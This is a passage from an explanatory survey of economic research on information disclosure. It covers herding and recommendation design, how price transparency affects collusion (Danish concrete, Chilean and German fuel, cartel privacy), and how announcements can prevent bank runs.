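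If people occasionally receive signals of almost unlimited strength, someone eventually overturns every wrong herd. But this can take so long that the expected number of mistakes is infinite, depending on how often strong signals arrive. Suppose the chance that someone's signal alone leads them to put probability below $q$ on a given option being right is roughly proportional to $q^{\alpha}$ when $q$ is small. If every choice is visible, the expected number of mistakes is finite when $\alpha<1$ and infinite when $\alpha\ge 1$.

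Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, proved that no disclosure rule can make the expected number of mistakes finite when $\alpha\ge 1$, which earlier research had left as an open question. People who are told a lot about past choices mostly ignore their own signals, so the designer learns little from what they do, while telling them less makes their choices more revealing but more often wrong. The obstacle is people's incentives rather than a shortage of information, because a planner who could dictate how people use their signals would avoid this conflict.

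Brandl and colleagues also considered subsidies for choosing the less popular option. When someone turns down a large subsidy and follows the crowd, later people have stronger evidence that the crowd is right. The planner must be able to offer substantial subsidies to infinitely many people, but can keep the expected payout as small as desired.

Hiding choices can still help despite their theorem. In a population of 100, waiting for a lead of five cuts the expected number of mistakes by more than two-thirds. But a designer can't expect a cleverer disclosure rule to keep that number below a fixed limit as the population grows.

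### Recommendations that persuade people to explore

In many markets, people start with no private signals, and someone has to try a product before anyone can learn about it. Each person would prefer that somebody else take the risk. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, studied a planner who learns what happened to earlier users and chooses what to tell the next one. The planner can hide the earlier choices and their results and give only a recommendation.

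Suppose guests arrive one at a time in a town with two new hotels. Hotel A is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8 to every guest, an average of 5. Hotel B is worth 10 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise, an average of 4. A booking site learns a hotel's value as soon as one guest has stayed there, and guests know their place in the queue.

If the site reveals nothing, everyone chooses A. If it reveals everything, the first guest chooses A, and the second tries B only if A turned out to be worth 2. If A is worth 8, nobody ever tries B, even though B would be better 40% of the time.

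The site can do better with the following rule.

1. It recommends A to the first guest.
2. It recommends B to the second guest whenever A is worth 2, and half the time when A is worth 8. A guest who hears "B" thinks A is worth 2 with a probability of two-thirds. A is therefore worth 4 on average, the same as B, and the guest is willing to try B.
3. If nobody has tried B yet, it recommends B to the third guest. Otherwise it recommends the better hotel. A third guest who hears "B" can expect 7.3 from B and 5.8 from A, because the recommendation often means that B has turned out well.
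4. It recommends the better hotel to everyone else.

| What the site reveals | First guest | Second guest | Third guest | Each later guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Every choice and result | 5 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Recommendations only | 5 | 5 | 5.8 | 7 |

For 100 guests, the total is 500 if the site reveals nothing, 657.8 if it reveals everything and 694.8 if it gives only recommendations. A site that could order the second guest to try B would reach 695. This fits Kremer and colleagues' result that, as the number of people grows, the best recommendations do as well as a planner who can ignore people's incentives.

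The site has to hide choices as well as results. If the third guest could see that the second had stayed at A, they would know that A was worth 8 and that nobody had tried B, so they would refuse a recommendation to try B.

In *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, Che and Hörner (2015) studied a site that recommends a new product to some users before it knows whether the product is good. In the version published in 2018, they found that the site should recommend the product very little just after its release, then gradually more often, and stop once it becomes pessimistic about the product.

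A simple calculation shows why it should start slowly. Suppose a film is worth $10 if it is good and nothing otherwise, a ticket costs $5, and the chance that the film is good is 40%. Let $g$ be the probability that the site has already found out that the film is good. If it has, it recommends the film to everyone. If it has learned nothing, it recommends the film to a share $s$ of users, who can't tell which case they are in. They are willing to buy a ticket as long as

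$$s\le\frac{5g}{1+5g}.$$

The site can therefore recommend an untested film to 20% of users when $g$ is 5%, and to 43% when $g$ is 15%. Nobody would follow the recommendation if there were no chance that the site knew something about the film. Che and Hörner note that this initial credibility can come from the site's own research or from naive users who try the product anyway.

Under these rules, some people take risks for others. Compared with full disclosure, the second hotel guest gets 5 instead of 6 and the third gets 5.8 instead of 6.6, while everyone after them gains. *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, describes the same trade-off, in which users benefit as a group but some bear a heavier burden. If guests could choose when to receive a recommendation, they would all prefer to wait for someone else to go first. Hörner said in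 a talk on *Optimal Design for Social Learning* that full transparency may then be best. Full transparency may also be best if the designer can't observe what each user gives up to try the product.

Recommendations can also encourage people to investigate before they choose. *Crowd Learning without Herding* considers people who must acquire their own signals. A person who knew that past choices favoured one option might choose it without investigating. The planner therefore tells each person either to acquire a signal and follow it, or to take a particular action without one.

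### When people want different things

The hotel guests all had the same tastes, so once the site had found a hotel worth 10, it didn't need to learn about the other. When tastes differ, people benefit from knowing about every good option. *Balanced Social Learning* (Koh and Li, 2025) shows that this gives a designer another reason to delay disclosing earlier users' experiences.

Suppose each of two products is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good one is worth $10 more than a bad one. Each person also has a taste for each product, worth anywhere from $0 to $4. If the first review proves that one product is good, that product has an expected advantage of $5 over the untested one. Tastes can differ by at most $4, so nobody ever buys the untested product. Half the time, the untested product is good too. When it is, people who prefer its style miss out, and the average person loses $0.67.

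If the designer instead withholds the reviews for a while, people choose according to taste and about half buy each product, so everyone learns about both when the designer publishes the reviews. Koh and Li proved that a long silence followed by full disclosure makes an efficient outcome almost certain if some people would choose each option at the start. If everyone initially prefers the same option, as the hotel guests did, silence produces no information about the other one, and no disclosure rule comes close to full efficiency.

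Full transparency can also work well, but under much stricter conditions. Each review must change people's beliefs only slightly, and in a particular way. For example, reviews might occasionally prove that a product is bad but otherwise make people only a little more optimistic. Reviews that suddenly prove a product is good most discourage people from trying the alternative. Faster learning from reviews is therefore not always better, although earlier research found that it was with only one product.

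### What experiments show

Letting people see earlier answers can make a crowd less accurate. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* collected more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 participants. On average across all questions, the crowd did better than its average member. In some but not all cases, social influence led to herding and made the crowd's answers worse.

Independent choices don't always produce better results, however. In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) compared independent votes on teaching material with votes that people cast after seeing earlier ones. Students learned more from the material that sequential voting identified, possibly because visible votes direct people towards promising material, which they then test for themselves. In the herding models, by contrast, people receive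 their signals whatever others do, so visible choices can't help them decide what to investigate.

In Sgroi's *The Right Choice at the Right Time*, subjects could delay their decisions, at a cost, to watch others. They mostly learned from others as the theory predicts, and herds were very common, including some on the wrong choice. But many subjects who had followed a mistaken majority waited longer in later decisions. A designer who wants several independent early choices may therefore need to set a deadline for them as well as hide what others chose.

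## Visible moves as triggers: price collusion and runs

Competing sellers and bank depositors gain or lose from what the others do, unlike the diners in the herding models, so a visible move can trigger a response. A shop that sees its rival cut a price may cut its own. If sellers expect this, they may not cut prices in the first place, and prices can stay high. A depositor who sees others withdraw their money may rush to do the same, and if depositors expect this, a sound bank can fail.

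### How visible prices sustain a high price

Suppose the two shops from the earlier price example now set prices at the same time every month. A shop that charges $p$ while its rival charges $q$ again sells $1-p+q/2$ units at no cost. If they competed for only one month, both would charge 2/3 and earn 0.444 each. Their combined profit would be highest if both charged 1, and each would then earn 0.5. But a shop that charged 0.75 while its rival charged 1 would earn 0.5625 that month.

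The shops can keep the price at 1 without a contract if each expects a price cut to end the arrangement. Suppose that once a shop learns its rival has undercut it, both charge 2/3 from then on. Let $\delta$ be the value today of a dollar of profit next month, and let $k$ be the number of months a shop can undercut before its rival responds. Write $\pi^C$, $\pi^D$ and $\pi^N$ for the monthly profit from cooperating, undercutting and competing. Cooperating pays if

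$$\pi^C\ \ge\ (1-\delta^k)\,\pi^D+\delta^k\,\pi^N,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta^k\ \ge\ \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

For these shops, the fraction on the right is 9/17, or about 0.53. If a shop sees a price cut at once and responds the next month, $\delta$ needs to be at least 0.53. If it takes three months to respond, $\delta$ must be at least 0.81, and if it takes a year, 0.95.

Shops too impatient to sustain a price of 1 can still sustain a lower one. The table shows the highest price that the same threat can sustain when $\delta=0.9$.

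| Months before the rival responds | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.71 |
| It never responds | 0.67 |

A regulator who wants low prices may therefore want to hide the shops' prices from each other. A visible first price also raised prices in the earlier one-shot example, but the follower responded within the same round. Here, the shops keep prices high because they fear how their rivals will respond in later rounds.

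A shop that can't see its rival's price may not know whether a fall in its own sales comes from a secret discount by the rival or from weak demand. Economists have regarded secret discounts as a threat to collusion since George Stigler wrote about them in 1964.

### Danish concrete

Denmark's competition authority took the opposite view in 1993 and decided to publish the prices that each supplier of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, hoping that builders would shop around. Suppliers posted list prices but gave individual customers confidential discounts, which averaged more than 25% of the list price. The authority collected invoices from 18 production sites in three regions and reported prices for two grades of concrete about every quarter, with a delay of around three months.

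Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. The authority published its first report on 8 April 1994 and its second on 5 July. Between April and July, prices around Aarhus rose by 20–25%. Firms' prices there initially varied by up to 30% around the average, but this variation fell to 2–4%, and the largest discounts disappeared.

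The study had no control group and no prices from before January 1994, so it had to rule out other explanations indirectly. Construction was recovering, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when production was over 50% higher than in 1994, plants used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages barely changed and cement became cheaper. The regional pattern also fits collusion. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the reports covered only half the production sites, and in Northern Jutland, where the firms were too far apart to compete much.

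The firms would have struggled to set up such a system themselves. Albaek and colleagues point out that a firm that wants to give secret discounts also wants to lie about them to its trade association, whereas the authority used real invoices. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996. Albaek and colleagues also cite research on American railways, where freight rates rose after Congress required contract terms to be disclosed.

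### Petrol prices in Chile and Germany

Publishing prices can also help buyers find the cheapest seller, which makes undercutting more rewarding. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, combines the two effects in a model of two petrol stations at opposite ends of a street. Driving the length of the street costs $t$. A share $\varphi$ of drivers know both prices, and the rest choose a station without comparing them. If the stations are equally good, Luco's conditions imply that the highest price they can sustain above cost is

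$$\frac{t}{\varphi}\cdot\frac{1+3D}{1-D},$$

where $D$ is the value today of a peso earned at the moment the rival responds, like $\delta^k$ above. The formula applies as long as $D$ is small enough that an undercutting station wouldn't win every informed driver.

Suppose $t$ is 10 pesos and half of drivers are informed. If publication lets stations detect price cuts sooner, so that $D$ rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the highest sustainable price rises from 24 to 34 pesos above cost. Publication then lowers the price only if it also raises the share of informed drivers above 70%.

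In 2012, Chile's government required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and update them within fifteen minutes of any change. The website covered the Santiago region in March and the whole country by July, so Luco could compare areas already covered with areas not yet covered, using data from six cities. Stations' margins rose by about 9% on average, or 6.5 pesos per litre, and the increase was similar across brands.

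Margins rose by around 12% in the poorest areas but fell by 4% in the richest, where drivers searched for prices more often on a phone app. Luco estimated that a driver who filled a 50-litre tank every week could save $8 to $38 a year by choosing the cheapest nearby station instead of a random one. The average station earned about $27,000 more in 2013. The link between searching and margins is less certain than the average increase in margins, because nobody assigned search behaviour at random and the app's records don't show whether a driver or a station manager was searching.

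Publication had a better result for drivers in Germany. Since September 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change in real time to a central database, which passes the data to websites and apps. In *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023) compared German stations with stations in France, where the rules didn't change, weighting the French data to match German price trends before the reform. Publication lowered petrol prices by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%. After five months, the effect settled between 1% and 2% for both fuels. These changes are large for the stations because taxes and crude oil make up most of the price.

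The difference between the two fuels helps explain why prices fell. In the model that Montag and colleagues use, informed drivers buy from the cheapest station and the rest choose one at random. If $v$ is the most drivers will pay above cost and $\varphi$ is again the informed share, drivers pay an average of $v(1-\varphi)$ above cost. If publication informs a fraction $\Delta$ of the uninformed drivers, this average falls by $v\Delta(1-\varphi)$, which is larger when fewer drivers were informed at the start. Diesel drivers drive about twice as far as petrol drivers, so they already had more reason to compare prices. The same stations sell both fuels, so differences between sellers can't explain why petrol prices fell more.

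German stations also had less to learn from publication than Danish concrete firms did. The large German chains already required their stations to check local rivals' prices several times a day, so publication mainly informed drivers. In Denmark, sellers learned about their rivals' secret discounts. In Chile, the outcome depended on how much local drivers used the data. Before publishing prices, a regulator should therefore find out whether sellers already know what their rivals charge.

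How easily buyers can use the information also matters. A year after the German reform, 44 websites and app developers were distributing the prices, according to Montag, and prices fell further where local radio stations broadcast them. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026), in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, add that publication lowers prices more where there are many sellers.

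A regulator can also show buyers only some of the prices. Austria publishes prices only for the cheaper half of petrol stations, which *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* describes as giving stations another reason to compete. Martin (2020), in *Market Transparency and Consumer Search*, estimated that German drivers would do best if they saw only the cheapest 20% of prices, which would reduce their spending by 1.2% because stations would compete to appear on the list. But if the list were too short, drivers would miss stations that suited them better.

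Hiding rivals' prices from only one seller can weaken price competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that this happened in a petrol market after one firm lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices following an antitrust settlement. A firm that can't follow its rivals' prices closely is in effect committed to its own price, much like the price leader in the one-shot example.

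### Cartels that hide information from their own members

Members of a cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, hid their individual sales from one another. At meetings in Italy they passed a calculator around the table and each firm secretly added its own sales, so that they learned only the total. They had little legal reason to be discreet, since the cartel was illegal anyway. Their secrecy is surprising if visible prices help firms to collude, because cartels should then share as much information as they can.

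Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) argue in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that information helps a cartel catch members who cheat and adjust prices to demand, but also helps a cheat decide where to undercut and by how much. In the cartels they consider, each firm sells only in its home territory. A firm can easily tell when a rival enters its territory, and it doesn't need to know about demand elsewhere to set its own price. More information about rivals therefore only makes cheating more profitable, so the firms must be more patient to sustain the agreement.

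In one example, ten firms each have their own home market. Demand in a market is $s-p$, where $s$ is 3 or 4 and has a 90% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. The home firm has no costs, while an intruder pays 1 per unit. The home firm charges 1.55 after a period of low demand and 1.95 after a period of high demand.

An intruder who doesn't know which price to expect can charge just under 1.55 and win the market for certain, which earns 1.07 on average. Charging just under 1.95 would win only half the time and earn 0.93. But an intruder who has seen every firm's prices and sales can charge just under the actual price in each market and earn 1.35 on average. One foreign market always moves in the opposite direction to the intruder's own, so the intruder can predict its price with or without this information. Sugaya and Wolitzky's formulas imply that the agreement holds if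 $\delta$ is at least 0.79 when firms see only total sales, but requires at least 0.82 when they see everything.

Hiding earlier prices can help a cartel even if demand and costs never change. Suppose a firm must sometimes charge a low price to keep a rival out of its market, and will do so only if it can charge a high price in the next period. If the rival saw the low price, it would know a high one was coming and would enter then. A mediator can tell the firm to alternate between high and low prices without telling the rival which comes next. The rival then never thinks a high price is more than 50% likely, so it stays out.

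If firms can't easily detect entry into their markets, some information again helps them collude. In another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, collusion is easiest when firms have moderately accurate information, and equally hard when they have perfect information or no information beyond their own sales.

Several real cartels fit this theory. A European cartel in copper plumbing tubes, which divided Europe into home markets, at first circulated each firm's sales but later had a statistical bureau report only totals. Sugaya and Wolitzky identify four cartels that limited information this way. Three of them protected home markets, compared with 10 of the other 20 cartels in the same survey, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Another possible reason for reporting only totals is that firms report more honestly when rivals won't see their individual figures.

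*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) studies a bidding ring that hid the planned winning bid from its other members when it feared they might cheat. A member who wanted to steal the contract then had to guess how low to bid, and might break the agreement and still lose.

Firms accused of price-fixing sometimes argue that they can't have colluded because they shared so little information. Wolitzky told MIT News that the new theory weakens this defence. The theory also complicates the advice to regulators, because hiding sellers' prices from one another makes it harder to punish price cuts but could make an agreement to divide up the market more stable.

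A cartel may also want to control what its members learn. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies an intermediary, such as a shared pricing algorithm, that observes demand or costs and decides what to tell the firms. The best policy for the cartel is upper censorship, in which the intermediary reports values below some cutoff exactly and all higher values only as "high". This makes prices more rigid and sometimes pushes them above the monopoly level.

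### Stopping a run by announcing survival

In a bank run, each creditor wants to leave if enough others will. *Diffusing Coordination Risk* (Basak and Zhou, 2020) describes a bank that fails if more than a share $\theta$ of its creditors leave. If $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, the bank survives if everyone stays and fails if everyone leaves. Creditors decide one after another, and each has a rough private estimate of $\theta$. Suppose they stay only if they think the bank has more than a 70% chance of survival.

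If the designer hides all withdrawals, the creditors in effect choose simultaneously. If every value of $\theta$ is also equally likely beforehand, the bank fails whenever $\theta$ is below 0.7, even though it could have survived if everyone had stayed.

Showing every move doesn't reliably prevent a run. When there are very many creditors, they may all leave even if they know $\theta$ and see every withdrawal. A limited number of players can reason backwards from the last one and settle on the outcome that is best for them. But in a currency attack, the best outcome for speculators may be the collapse the central bank wants to avoid.

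Basak and Zhou propose hiding individual withdrawals but announcing at regular intervals whether the bank could still survive if nobody else left. They call these announcements viability tests. If the tests are frequent enough, no creditor leaves a bank that has passed the latest one. This result covers equilibria in which creditors leave when their estimates fall below some cutoff.

For example, suppose each creditor's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere within 0.25 of the true $\theta$. The designer divides the creditors into five equal groups and runs a test before each group decides.

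1. Suppose the bank passes the last test, and the fifth group plans to leave if their estimates are below some cutoff. Let $x$ be the share of this group who would leave a bank that only just survives.
2. The group contains 20% of all creditors, so it can bring down only banks whose strength is within $0.2x$ of the minimum needed to pass the test.
3. A creditor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff also considers it possible that the bank is strong enough to survive. These possible strengths cover a range of $0.5x$. The creditor therefore thinks the chance of survival is at least $0.5x/(0.5x+0.2x)$, or 71%.
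4. This is above 70%, so the creditor prefers to stay. No such cutoff can be an equilibrium, and nobody in the last group leaves.
5. The fourth group knows that the fifth will stay if the bank passes the next test. The same calculation then persuades the fourth group to stay, and so on back to the first.

With four groups, the figure in step 3 falls to 67%, which is too low to rule out a run. If the only test is at the start, banks weaker than 0.7 may still fail. Tests must be more frequent when private estimates are more accurate, because creditors with low estimates are then surer that the bank is weak. If estimates were always within 0.05 of the truth, this calculation would require 24 groups.

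Basak and Zhou also analyzed a case with just two tests and a different distribution of errors, and found five equilibria. In the best one, no creditor leaves a bank that could survive, while in the worst, the bank needs a strength of at least 0.66 to survive.

A borrower can create such tests by spreading its debts over many repayment dates. Each time it repays some creditors, the others learn that it has survived so far. If it fails a test, the remaining creditors leave, but by then they could not save it whatever they did.

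In this model, creditors can't choose when to decide. In *Panics and Early Warnings*, Basak and Zhou (2025) let people choose when to attack, if at all. They assume that waiting lowers people's payoff and that people have some doubt about whether their actions are correct. The designer promises to warn everyone promptly if disaster is coming. People then do best to wait for the warning and follow it, so panic can't bring down a sound institution.

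### Information held back in case things go wrong

A designer may be able to prevent a run without announcing anything unless people start to leave. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies players who reconsider their choices at random times and can reverse them later. Players see how many others are participating, so past moves aren't hidden, but the designer holds back news about the underlying facts, such as whether a bank is sound.

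The designer stays silent while enough people take the action it prefers. If participation falls too far short of a target, the designer releases a public signal that will probably make people slightly more optimistic but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic. For example, if people think a bank is 60% likely to be sound, the signal might have a 90% chance of raising this to 63% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 33%. The average is still 60%, as it must be if people interpret the signal correctly.

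Small improvements are enough because people care about what others will do next. Suppose everyone would stay, whatever the others did, if they thought the bank was more than 80% likely to be sound. At 78%, they know that if people start to leave, a signal will probably push the figure above 80% and others will then stay, so they stay too. At 76%, they expect others to stay at 78%, so they also stay, and the same reasoning repeats at lower and lower probabilities. The argument requires that some possible facts would make people want to stay even if everyone else left.

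The name comes from a put option, which lets an investor sell an asset at a guaranteed price and so protects against a fall in its price. The promise of information similarly protects people against the risk that others will leave. In the main model, which has very many players, the promise keeps participation at the target level, so the designer never has to release the signal.

Koh and colleagues proved that this policy makes the outcome with the most participation the only equilibrium, whereas in the one-shot games discussed earlier, the designer often had to accept less participation to rule out worse equilibria. Under this policy, the designer also has almost no reason to break its promise once people start leaving. Even if the signal makes people more pessimistic, it leaves enough doubt for further signals to restore their confidence.
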